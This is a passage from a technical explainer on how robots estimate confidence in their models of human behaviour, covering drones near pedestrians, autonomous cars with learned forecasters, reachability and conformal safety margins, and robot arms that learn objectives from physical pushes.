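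In the first set-up the drone's model was complete, because people walked in a straight line to a goal that the drone knew. All three versions did about equally well in distance and time. Fisac and colleagues had expected the low-confidence drone to be safe but slow, yet it was not slow. They conclude that inferring β does no harm when the model is good. That is true, but neither inferring β nor trusting the model brought any benefit here.

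The second set-up had the same start and goal, but with a coffee spill on the way that the drone did not know about. The drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two came closer. It also reached its goal sooner than either of them. This is the method's best result, since keeping a greater distance would normally take longer.

The low-confidence drone came closer too, although it ought to be the most cautious of the three, and Fisac and colleagues do not explain why. The 1% threshold suggests a possible reason. If a drone thought the person equally likely to be anywhere in the room, a square 0.3 metres wide would have only a 0.7% chance of containing her, so without the safety bubble every position would pass the test, including one directly in her path. The bubble makes the square larger, and a width of about 0.37 metres is enough to reach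 1%, but the margin is small. Predictions at β = 0.05 do remain concentrated around her for the first moments, so the problem would mainly affect the later part of a plan. The drone could then set off on a route that passes the test only because its predictions are so vague, and have to swerve when she gets near, which would make it slower as well as less safe.

In the third set-up, people walked in a triangle, first to two goals on the drone's list and then back to the start, which was not on it. All three versions of the drone kept about the same distance from the person, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster than the other two. This set-up tests a wrong list of goals most directly, and it gives no evidence that the confidence estimate makes the drone safer.

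Fisac and colleagues report these results only in box plots and words, so it is hard to tell how much closer the drones with a fixed β came in the spill experiment. The baselines use values of β at opposite ends of the range, chosen to show typical ways of failing, and they do show them. A fixed β of 1 would have been harder to beat. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting β and how much from avoiding two extreme values.

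Another limit is that the recorded people cannot react to the simulated drone, however close it comes. The model also assumes that people ignore the drone. Fisac and colleagues consider this realistic for tiny drones that try not to disturb anyone, and argue that if people do tend to step aside, this can only help. They also flew a real drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie, around a person in their laboratory, but as a demonstration without measurements.

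### Flights with people who react

According to its abstract, the journal article ends with a real flight in which a small drone safely shared a space with a walking person. Its safety analysis connects the predictions to reachability, the study of which states a person or machine could reach in a given time. For a person walking at 1 metre per second, these states form a disc whose radius grows by 1 metre every second. In a talk with the same title, Bajcsy (2019) presents the confidence estimate as a way to determine which part of this disc the robot must avoid. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies a related idea to cars. Other work on driving uses conformal prediction, which sets the safety margin from a forecasting model's past errors.

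Bajcsy and colleagues tested the confidence estimate with two Crazyflies and two volunteers who had to walk round each other to reach their goals. The drones' model predicted each person's motion as if the other were not there, because the computation needed to predict people jointly grows very quickly with their number. The researchers relied on β to make up for this, and in the demonstration it did. When the two people began to move round each other, neither matched the model, so the predictions widened and one drone waited until they had passed. In a larger simulation, five drones reached their goals among ten pedestrians.

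Wider predictions become a problem when there are more people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot at up to 1.1 metres per second through a room with as many as five people walking between random goals. Their method follows 8,192 random samples in parallel on a graphics processor, each with a goal and a β drawn from the joint belief, and predicts ten steps ahead for one person in about 8 milliseconds. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast walking for anybody the camera detected standing still. The predictions for that person are then narrow by assumption and will be wrong at the moment she starts walking.

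Lu and colleagues report near-misses between the robot and people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. β should detect such mismatches, but their robot had less protection than Fisac and colleagues' drone. Lu and colleagues left out the tracking error bound, which they suggest adding as a remedy. Their planner also penalised a position only when the risk of collision reached 10%, ten times Fisac and colleagues' limit. In one of the two experiments, the robot kept to its previous path if it could not find a collision-free one in time. The near-misses therefore show that a confidence estimate alone is not enough to keep a robot at a distance from people, but not that Fisac and colleagues' whole system is unsafe.

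Lu and colleagues also noticed that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict. This complicates the argument that considerate people can only help. Somebody who steps aside to let the robot pass is no longer walking straight to her goal, so a model that leaves out the robot will give her a low β, and the robot will prepare for her to go in any direction.

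## Predicting drivers and pedestrians with learned forecasters and safety guarantees

The drone's model of a walking person needed only a few goals and a speed. A driver also responds to lane markings, stop signs and other cars, which are hard to capture together in a reward function. Many developers of self-driving cars therefore train a neural network on recorded traffic to forecast what each driver will do next. Such a forecaster has no explicit reward, and so no rationality coefficient, but it can still assign high confidence to wrong forecasts, especially for manoeuvres that are rare in its training data.

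### Tempering a learned forecast

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal add a confidence estimate to Trajectron++, a neural network that takes in the road map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. For each moment of the next three seconds, the network outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over a driver's steering rate and acceleration. Nakamura and Bansal keep its mean μ and divide its covariance Σ, which measures the spread, by β:

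driver's action ~ Gaussian(mean μ, covariance Σ ÷ β)

At β = 1 the forecast is unchanged, and at β = 0.25 its standard deviation doubles. This is the Boltzmann choice model with the logarithm of the forecast's probability density as the reward. With that reward, exp(β × reward) is the density raised to the power β, which for a Gaussian divides the covariance by β. Raising a density to a power in this way is called *tempering*. Here β measures only how well the network forecasts this driver.

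As β approaches 0, the distribution flattens towards a uniform one. Nakamura and Bansal set a minimum β of 0.03, where the standard deviation is 5.8 times the original.

The car keeps a belief over two confidence values, the floor and 1, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule after each observed action. Suppose acceleration is the only control, and the driver accelerates three standard deviations harder than the forecast mean. The probability of the floor then rises to 93%. The car uses the average of the two values, weighted by the belief, which is about 0.1, so the forecast becomes 3.2 times as wide. In this example, any action more than about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean lowers confidence, and any closer action raises it.

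Before each new observation, the car mixes a little of the original 50/50 belief back in, as the drone did. Nakamura and Bansal found that a higher floor makes the car slower to regain confidence. This happens because the two values of β then give similar predictions. With a floor of 0.03, an action that exactly matches the forecast multiplies the odds of β = 1 by 5.8, but with a floor of 0.25 it only doubles them.

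### Looking up where the other car could go

To find which parts of the road a planner should avoid, Nakamura and Bansal use the *forward reachable tube*, the set of all states the other car could reach within the next three seconds if its driver's actions stay within given limits. They set these limits symmetrically around the forecast mean to enclose 7.5% of the tempered distribution's probability.

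This range is narrow, extending 0.09 standard deviations either side of the mean at β = 1 and 0.54 of the original standard deviations at the floor. Even at the floor, the limits cover only about 41% of the untempered forecast for each control. The tube is wider than this suggests, because it allows the driver to hold the most extreme permitted action for the full three seconds. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% because it gave tubes about the same size as those Trajectron++'s developers had obtained by random sampling. The tube at low confidence does not contain everything the driver could physically do, so any assurance of safety depends on the driver staying within the limits.

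Nakamura and Bansal find the tube with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves a partial differential equation for a function that is negative exactly at the states inside the tube. Standard solvers store this function on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they rarely handle more than six. They are also too slow to solve the problem again whenever β changes. Nakamura and Bansal therefore solve it for all limits in advance. They treat the limits as extra state variables that never change, which brings the problem to 14 dimensions, and train a neural network called DeepReach to satisfy the equation.

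On the road, the car calculates the limits on the driver's actions from the forecast and β, then queries the trained network, which takes 3.7 milliseconds on average. The stored tubes depend on β only through these limits. The network only approximates the solution, so its errors carry over into the region the car avoids.

### A U-turn and a stop sign

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. They looked for manoeuvres that are rare in the data, where the forecaster, Trajectron++, was likely to fail. In one scene, a car waiting in the rightmost lane makes a U-turn across the intersection. In the other, a driver goes through a stop sign while the cars around him remain stopped. Trajectron++ uses the movements of neighbouring cars, so it forecast that he would wait too.

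The self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second (76 kilometres per hour). It keeps to its lane and brakes if its path enters the other car's tube within three seconds.

| Scene | Confidence estimate | Distance to stop line when the car detects the danger | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | Yes | 52.5 m | 4.2 m/s² | Stops before the line |
| U-turn | No | 10.5 m | 10 m/s², the maximum | Collides |
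| Stop sign | Yes | 47.8 m | 4.6 m/s² | Stops before the line |
| Stop sign | No | 5.8 m | 10 m/s², the maximum | Collides |

In both scenes the confidence estimate gives the car 42 more metres, or two more seconds, to react. At this speed the car needs 22 metres to stop even with the hardest braking, so without the estimate it detects the danger too late. Confidence falls sharply as the other car begins its manoeuvre and recovers as the forecasts come to match its motion.

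Nakamura and Bansal hand-picked these two scenes and manually tuned the floor until the car was safe in both without being overly cautious. They do not report how often the same settings would make the car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, which a wider tube makes more likely. Tempering also does not shift the mean of the forecast. If the forecaster predicts that another car will stay still but that car turns left, tempering widens the forecast equally to the left and right, so the autonomous car avoids road on the right that the other driver is not going to use.

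### Keeping every likely action

A confidence estimate falls only after a person has done something unexpected, so the predictions may be too narrow until then. Bansal and colleagues' predictor avoids this delay by treating all likely actions as equally probable. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) develops the predictor further.

An action counts as likely if its probability is above a threshold δ. The probabilities depend on the robot's belief about the person's goal, so the predictor also computes how that belief would change along each path she might take. Otherwise it would in effect treat her as picking a new goal at every step.

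The threshold can allow a wide range of headings. The model spreads her heading around the direction of her goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If her goal is certain and δ = 0.02, the predictor discards only headings more than about 114 degrees away from it.

In simulations with two modelled goals, the predicted region covered about 45% of the area the person could physically reach, roughly twice as much as an ordinary Bayesian prediction. But it still contained her true path when she walked erratically, headed for an unmodelled goal or went round an unmodelled obstacle. The Bayesian predictor did worse the further she departed from its model. When she went round an obstacle on the way to one goal, it assigned the other goal a probability close to 1. Predicting everything a person could physically do isn't practical either. In a test with a real wheeled robot, this forced a detour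 so wide that the robot left the test area.

Bansal and colleagues state that the region is reliable if every action that is likely given her true goal also counts as likely under the robot's belief, even if that belief is wrong about the goal. The region then contains every place she can reach through such actions.

When this condition fails, the predictor cannot detect it. An action below the threshold stays excluded even if the person has just taken it three times, whereas an estimate of β would have fallen. The simulations also don't show that the method outperforms confidence estimation, because the Bayesian predictor they used for comparison had a fixed spread and did not infer β. The group says it plans to combine the method with confidence estimation. The method also doesn't produce probabilities, so a planner cannot weigh a small risk against a long detour, and the computation it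 needs grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Drivers who react to the robot

People also respond to the robot, as Lu and colleagues' pedestrians did. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) model this response in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, treating merging traffic as a game with a leader and a follower. The leader acts expecting the other driver to accommodate her, and the follower plans around what the leader does. A driver's reward is a weighted sum of speed, comfort, progress, staying on course and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. The robot keeps a joint belief over the human driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

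The robot uses this belief in a *safety monitor*, a program that lets the planner drive but takes over when a collision threatens. The monitor relies on a *backward reachable tube*, the set of situations from which the robot could no longer be sure of escaping a collision if the other driver did the worst thing possible. The forward tube contains the places the other car could reach. A monitor that guards against every physically possible action is safe but intervenes constantly. Tian and colleagues discard driving trajectories with a probability of 0.001 or less and guard against the worst of the rest. If β is low for both roles, all trajectories become about equally likely, few are discarded, and the tube grows towards the one that guards against every physically possible action.

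They simulated 20 interactions for each type of driver in each of two settings. Neither monitor allowed a collision, but they intervened at very different rates. The figures are the average number of time steps per run in which the monitor took over:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
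| Plays the modelled game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, never responds | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive monitor treated noisy drivers much like good ones and distracted drivers as unpredictable, which is some evidence that a confidence estimate can separate noise from a wrong model. The separation is a matter of degree, however, since the noisy drivers still played a game the model contained. The monitor would presumably treat a sufficiently erratic driver as unpredictable too.

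Tian and colleagues then removed one part of the model at a time. Without β, the monitor always relied on the game, and the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. With β but without the game, the robot never collided, but it intervened in 24.7 time steps per run with a cooperative driver, about as often as the worst-case monitor. This model assumed that drivers ignore the robot, so it fit a cooperative driver badly and β was always low. The low β correctly indicated that the model was missing something, but the robot became efficient only when the game was included.

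All the drivers who could react were simulated. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars. The adaptive tube was considerably smaller than the worst-case one, but people still drove into situations that it classed as unsafe. The approach is also more complicated, because the robot has to solve two games at every update. The robot's belief needs some evidence before the tube grows, so a driver who seems cooperative and then stops paying attention is dangerous in the meantime.

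### Margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a safety margin for any forecaster from its past errors, and needs no model of why people act as they do. Suppose a designer has recorded 99 interactions and wants a margin that fails at most 10% of the time. She finds the largest forecast error in each interaction and uses the 90th smallest of these 99 errors as the margin. In general, with K recordings and a permitted failure rate ε, the margin is the nth smallest error, where n is (K + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

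If the next interaction comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the margin. This guarantee holds even for a bad forecaster, which gets a large margin. Strict limits need a lot of data. For a 1% failure rate, the formula gives an infinite margin with fewer than 99 recordings.

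In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built such margins into a planner and demonstrated it in a driving simulator at an intersection full of pedestrians. The margins hold with a probability the user chooses and require no assumption about how the pedestrians' movements arise.

The 90% is an average over interactions, though, so it may not hold for the particular person in front of the robot. If one driver in twenty makes a U-turn, the margin can fail for all the drivers who do and still meet its target. An estimate of β doesn't guarantee an average success rate, but it does adjust to the individual driver's behavior.

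The guarantee also fails if the robot's own behaviour changes how people move. A robot that adds a margin drives differently from the one in the recordings, and the people around it respond. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that avoid each other. They compared a margin calculated once with one recalculated over four rounds, retraining the forecaster and collecting new interactions each time. A miss means a vehicle's true position lay outside the predicted region.

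| Simulation | Permitted misses | Method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 vehicles | 15% | Calculated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 vehicles | 15% | Recalculated | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 vehicles | 10% | Calculated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 vehicles | 10% | Recalculated | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Without any margin, vehicles collided in 43% of the runs with two vehicles and 35% of the runs with three. The margin that was calculated only once was far too wide in one simulation, where it led to deadlocks, and far too narrow in the other, so a designer cannot correct for the effect just by making the margin a little wider.

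Binny and Dixit prove that recalculation settles on a stable margin if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. That does not always happen. In the simulation with three vehicles, a version that recalculated the margins without retraining the forecaster began to drift again when they ran it for longer. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots, and their simulations included no human participants.

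*Adaptive conformal prediction* corrects the margin while the robot is moving. The usual rule adjusts the failure rate α that the robot uses to calculate its margin:

new α = old α + step size × (ε − 1 if the last forecast missed, or ε − 0 if it did not)

With ε = 10%, one miss lowers α by as much as nine successes raise it, and a lower α widens the margin. If α falls to zero, the margin becomes infinite and a miss is impossible. This keeps α from drifting indefinitely, so the share of misses must approach 10% in the long run, even if people change their behaviour. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses prediction regions set this way to block unsafe actions while a robot plans under uncertainty.

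Like β, the adaptive margin adjusts to recent forecasts, widening after a surprise and narrowing when the forecasts are good. But a long-run average miss rate does not limit how many misses occur in a row, and a few consecutive misses while passing one pedestrian may be enough for a collision.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the usual circular region around each predicted position with an ellipse, and updates the ellipse's shape and size as new forecast errors are observed. Forecast errors can be larger in one direction than another, so a circle wide enough for the worst direction is wider than necessary in the others.

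*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) accounts for people's reactions by simulating how they would respond to the robot's current plan, recalculating the margins from the simulation, and then refining the plan. This reintroduces a model of human behaviour, so the margins are right for real people only to the extent that the simulated people move like them.

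## Pushing a robot arm to correct it

The drones and cars in the last two sections estimate β to stay out of people's way. A robot arm carrying a cup across a kitchen works within reach of its owner, who can push it if she dislikes its path. The robot then has to decide what to learn from the push.

Most robot arms don't learn from being pushed. They run an *impedance controller*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push and springs back when the person lets go, so someone who wants it to carry a cup lower has to hold it down all the way to the table. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people push a robot because its objective is wrong, so the robot should update the feature weights in that objective while it is still moving.

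### From a push to new weights

The arm's plan is a list of waypoints, and a push acts on only one of them. If the robot moved that waypoint alone, the path would have a spike in it. It bends the whole path instead:

deformed path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here the push is a list of zeros except at the moment of contact, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbours. For example, suppose a path has five waypoints with fixed ends, and A penalises jumps between neighbouring waypoints. A push that moves the middle waypoint by 10 centimetres then moves its two neighbours by 5 centimetres. The robot treats the deformed path as the one the person would have preferred.

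It then compares the features of the two paths. If ΔΦ is the feature totals of the deformed path minus those of the planned path, the standard update is:

new θ = old θ − α × ΔΦ

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If the push brought the cup closer to the table, the table-distance total fell, so its ΔΦ is negative and its weight goes up. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and follows it as soon as it is ready.

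The rule comes from the Boltzmann choice model with β fixed at 1. The probability of the deformed path has a sum over all possible paths in its denominator, which the robot approximates using its own planned path. This leaves exp(−θ · ΔΦ), where θ · ΔΦ is the sum of each weight times its feature change. The robot multiplies this by a bell-shaped prior with variance α, centred on the old weights, and the rule gives the θ that maximizes the product. The model also includes a cost for the person's effort, but that cost is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which θ is chosen. The standard update therefore ignores how hard she pushed and in which direction, except through the features of the deformed path.

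Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm. The learning arm needed less force and less contact time than a purely springy arm, and followed paths closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the springy arm. But in each task, the robot weighed only speed and the one feature that people had to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues say they assume the relevant features are given.

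### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose the robot's model includes distance to the table but not distance to people. The owner pushes the cup away from her body, and her hand drops a little. This example comes from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method that their 2020 article extends. The robot can register only that the cup is now lower, so it learns to carry cups closer to the table. If the table-distance total has fallen by 0.5, α is 1 and the old weight was 0, the new weight is 0.5, the same as if she had pushed the cup down on purpose. She may then have to push it back up, and the robot will learn from that too.

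Even when the robot knows the feature people mean to correct, they also change other features by accident, because it is hard to push a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule in which the robot assumes that each push is about a single feature, picks the one that changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

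In a test with twelve people, this rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction than the standard rule, which updates all the weights at once. When two features were wrong, the robot's final weights were also closer to the right ones. When only the distance to the table was wrong, the robot learned that distance less accurately than with the standard rule, but was better at leaving the cup's angle alone. Losey and colleagues found no significant difference in the force people applied or the time they spent.

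This rule cannot help with a missing feature, because the robot always picks one of the features it has. When the owner pushes the cup away from her body, the robot picks the distance to the table, because that feature changed most.

### Estimating β from wasted effort

Updating the full belief over θ and β would take too long while somebody is holding the arm. Bobu and colleagues avoid the full update by assuming that the person first chooses what features the path should have, and then looks for an easy push that produces them.

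The robot can judge the second step without knowing θ. All pushes that produce the same features have the same cost under any given θ, so that part of the cost cancels and only effort remains:

P(push u | β) = exp(−β × λ‖u‖²) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × λ‖v‖²) over all pushes v with the same effect on the features

The push u is a list of torques (twisting forces), one for each joint, and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares. The number λ measures how much the person minds effort.

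Let u* be the smallest push with the same effect. The robot finds it with a numerical optimiser. It then replaces the sum in the denominator with a bell curve centred on u*, whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√β. If the push has k dimensions, the logarithm of the probability becomes:

log P ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + terms that do not contain β

The first term favours a low β if the person pushed harder than she had to. The second favours a high β, because a more rational person would rarely choose any of the other pushes. The best β is where the two balance, which is where the derivative with respect to β is zero:

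k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The hat marks an estimate. The 2018 formula has no λ, which is the same as setting it to 1. For the arm with seven joints, k is 7. The difference in the denominator is the wasted effort, which did not help change the features the robot knows about. If somebody pushes straight down, nearly all her effort goes into lowering the cup and β̂ is high. If she pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have lowered the cup just as far, so β̂ is low. The robot then infers that she probably wasn't trying to lower the cup.

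### Three pushes

For example, suppose a push has one component away from the owner's body and another down towards the table. The robot's model includes only the distance to the table, which depends only on the downward component. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is 1 divided by the wasted effort.

| Push (away, down) | Smallest push with the same effect | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 25 − 16 = 9 | 0.11 |
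| (0.5, 4) | (0, 4) | 16.25 − 16 = 0.25 | 4 |
| (6, 8) | (0, 8) | 100 − 64 = 36 | 0.03 |

The second push is almost straight down and gets a high estimate. The third is in the same direction as the first but twice as hard, and its estimate is a quarter of the first's. A harder push at the same angle therefore looks less rational, although it is no less accurate.

In this example, β̂ depends only on the sideways component of the push. A push of (3, 40) is less than five degrees off vertical but gives a β̂ of 0.11, while a light nudge of (0.5, 0.5) is 45 degrees off and gives 4. So a strong or impatient person may look as if she wants something the robot doesn't know about, and a gentle person who really does want such a thing may look perfectly rational. The ratio of ‖u*‖² to ‖u‖² avoids this problem, since it is 0.64 for both (3, 4) and (6, 8), but it is not an estimate of β.

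The result also depends on how many features the robot models. If it also modeled the distance to her body, (3, 4) would be the only push with the same effect on both features. The wasted effort would then be zero and β̂ infinite, whatever she wanted. In general, a robot that models as many independent features as there are directions to push in can explain every push, just as Milli and colleagues' robot could explain every order once it had nine features for ten actions.

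Bobu and colleagues avoid this by calculating β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change more than one feature by accident. But this causes a problem when someone means to change two features at once. If the owner means to move the cup both down and away, and the robot knows both features, her push of (3, 4) gives a β̂ of 0.11 for the table and 0.06 for the distance to her body. When the robot assesses one feature, it treats the part of the push meant for the other as wasted effort.

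### Explained or not

Since no value of β is high or low in itself, Bobu and colleagues add a variable E with two possible values. E = 1 means that the features the robot knows can explain the push, and E = 0 means that they cannot. (In 2018 they called this variable "relevance".)

To learn how β̂ relates to E, they collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew the value of E in each case. For each feature, they fitted one curve to the β̂ values of the explained pushes and another to those of the unexplained ones. The curves are chi-squared distributions, which cover only positive numbers and have a long tail to the right. When a new push arrives, the robot starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

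P(E = 1 | β̂) = height of the explained curve at β̂ ÷ the sum of the heights of both curves at β̂

The robot also needs to know what each value of E implies for the features of the deformed path. If E = 1, the path should have a low cost under the person's θ, as in the standard update. If E = 0, its features have nothing to do with θ, and the robot treats them as random noise around the features of its planned path. Combining the two cases gives a damped update:

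new θ = old θ − α × w × ΔΦ

The factor w is the probability that the push was explained, given both β̂ and the size of the feature change:

w = G₁ ÷ (G₁ + G₀)

G₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) × exp(−new θ · ΔΦ)

G₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) × (ν/π)^(m/2) × exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

Here m is the number of features, and ν sets how tightly the noise clusters around the planned path, so a large ν means little noise. Since the new θ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve for it numerically. If P(E = 0 | β̂) is zero, w is 1 and the rule is the standard update. If P(E = 1 | β̂) is zero, the weights don't change.

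The owner's push away from her body again lowers the table-distance total by 0.5, with α equal to 1. This example assumes ν is also 1. If β̂ makes it 95% probable that the push was unexplained, the table weight rises from 0 to about 0.055 instead of 0.5. If β̂ makes it 90% probable that the push was explained, the weight rises to 0.48.

The damping only stops the robot from learning something false. It does not teach the robot to keep cups away from people, so the owner has to push the arm every time. Bobu and colleagues stress this limit. Learning the missing feature takes a different kind of input.

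### Recorded pushes

Bobu and colleagues ran a study with twelve people to test whether β̂ distinguishes the two kinds of push. The arm carried a cup along a fixed path without learning, and each participant pushed it once per run. The researchers asked participants to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle.

Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known various subsets of these features. A push to keep the cup away from the body counted as explained if the subset included that feature and as unexplained otherwise. This is a good design because the same push, clumsy or careful, can appear under both labels, so differences between people are unlikely to account for a difference between the groups.

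Explained pushes had a significantly higher β̂ on average than unexplained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). β̂ was close to zero for unexplained pushes and covered a wide range for explained ones. Bobu and colleagues attribute that range to differences in how well people pushed. Unexplained pushes also substantially changed the features the robot did know, so a robot using the standard update would have learned from them.

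The test compares average estimates, but judging a single push requires knowing how often the robot would catch an unexplained push and how often it would wrongly discount a good one. Bobu and colleagues report neither rate. An F of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom also means that the label accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. That figure may understate how well the estimate works, since β̂ becomes very large when hardly any effort is wasted, and a few such values can dominate the variation. But the estimates for explained pushes vary widely, so some probably fall near zero too, and the robot would mistake those pushes for ones about something missing from its model.

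All the participants were also trying to correct the robot, so the test covers ordinary clumsiness but not accidental pushes, such as an elbow bumping the arm. The robot should discount an accidental bump anyway, though it would be a mistake to conclude from one that a feature was missing.

### Four tasks with a learning robot

The second experiment tested whether the damped update helps people correcting a robot as it learns. Twelve people took part. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had experience with this arm. Each used both the standard update and the damped one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The curves for E came from the recorded pushes.

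In every task the arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table, starting with wrong weights:

| Task | What was wrong | Did the robot know this feature? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high above the table | Yes |
| 2 | Cup too high above the table | No |
| 3 | Cup at the wrong angle | Yes |
| 4 | Cup at the wrong angle | No |

The researchers showed participants the wrong path and the desired one before each task, so that everybody was teaching the same thing. In tasks 2 and 4, they also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes that appeared. They measured *regret*, the difference in features between the ideal path and the one the arm took, and the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is greater when a robot learns something wrong and has to unlearn it.

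| Measure | Robot lacks the feature (tasks 2 and 4) | Robot knows the feature (tasks 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the damped update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights moved | Shorter with the damped update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The experiment needed both kinds of task because a robot that ignored every push would learn nothing wrong in tasks 2 and 4 but would fail tasks 1 and 3. The damped update did well in tasks 2 and 4, with no statistically significant increase in regret in tasks 1 and 3. With only twelve people, this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good in tasks 1 and 3, and the p-value of 0.1584 leaves more room for doubt than the one of 0.9991.

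The study also gives some evidence that the calibration works for new people, since none of the participants had used the arm before. But the arm, the cup and the kind of movement were the same as in the recorded pushes, so it gives little evidence of how well the curves would work in another kitchen.

The participants filled in a questionnaire about each method. The damped update scored significantly better on questions about unintended learning, such as whether participants had to undo corrections they had given (p = 0.0046). The methods did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as participants wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). That is plausible, because in half the tasks neither robot could learn what they wanted. The p-value of 0.0046 does not match the printed statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about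 0.02, but the result would be significant at the 5% level either way.

Bobu and colleagues compared the damped update only with the standard one. They did not test it against the rule of updating one feature at a time, which Bajcsy, Losey and others had published earlier in 2018 and which also reduces unintended learning. So it is unclear how much of the improvement requires an estimate of β.

### Calibration and its limits

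The designer must choose two settings, λ and ν. Bobu and colleagues point out that the value of λ does not matter as long as it is the same during calibration and use. Doubling λ halves every β̂, including those used to fit the curves, so P(E = 1 | β̂) does not change.

The noise setting ν is harder to choose. If ν is close to zero, so is G₀, which makes w close to 1, and the robot learns from every push. The same happens if ν is very large, because the assumed noise is then too small to explain any real push. The designer has to find a value in between, for which the calibration pushes with E = 0 barely change the weights and those with E = 1 change them properly.

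The same formula can fail to damp large corrections. In the example above, suppose the push lowered the table-distance total by 3 instead of 0.5, and β̂ still gave a 95% probability that the push was unexplained. Under the noise model, a change that big is almost impossible, so w rises above 0.99 and the robot learns nearly the full amount. A harder push thus lowers β̂ but can also remove nearly all the damping. With a well-chosen ν, this would happen only for corrections much larger than those in the calibration data.

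Calibration also needs pushes with known labels, which Bobu and colleagues could get only by telling people what to correct. An owner at home doesn't label her pushes, and if she did, the robot wouldn't need the estimate, because her labels would tell it when it lacked a feature. The researchers say they cannot yet calibrate automatically, and that without calibration both settings can have "profound effects" on how well the method works.

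The optimiser that searches for u* can return a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess, although starting from no push worked reasonably well. Ideally the robot would update 60 times a second, but planning a path takes longer than a sixtieth of a second, and the arm doesn't register another push until it has finished the last update.

Besides clumsiness or a missing feature, β̂ can also be low because the person doesn't save effort in the way the Boltzmann model assumes. Someone who braces the arm with both hands, or exaggerates a push to make sure the robot notices, can produce a low β̂ even if the robot's features are complete. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot tell a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people act.

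### More evidence than one push

The robot calculates a separate β̂ for each push and damps each update accordingly. One sideways push could be a slip, but five in the same direction are very unlikely to be. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating corrections as independent. Its method uses the connections between corrections to infer what the person wants. The same information might help a robot notice a feature missing from its model, since random errors would point in different directions.

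The timing of a correction is informative too. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people and trained models of how they valued the robot's behaviour. One model learned from what people changed, assuming only that they preferred the corrected path to the one it replaced. Others learned from the movement before the correction, for example by assuming that it got steadily worse until the person stepped in. What people changed was better for inferring their goals, and the earlier movement was good for predicting when they would correct the robot. Bobu and colleagues' estimate uses only the push, not its timing. If an owner kept stepping in when, by the robot's own features, nothing was getting worse, that would be another sign of a missing feature, and it would not depend on how precisely she pushed.

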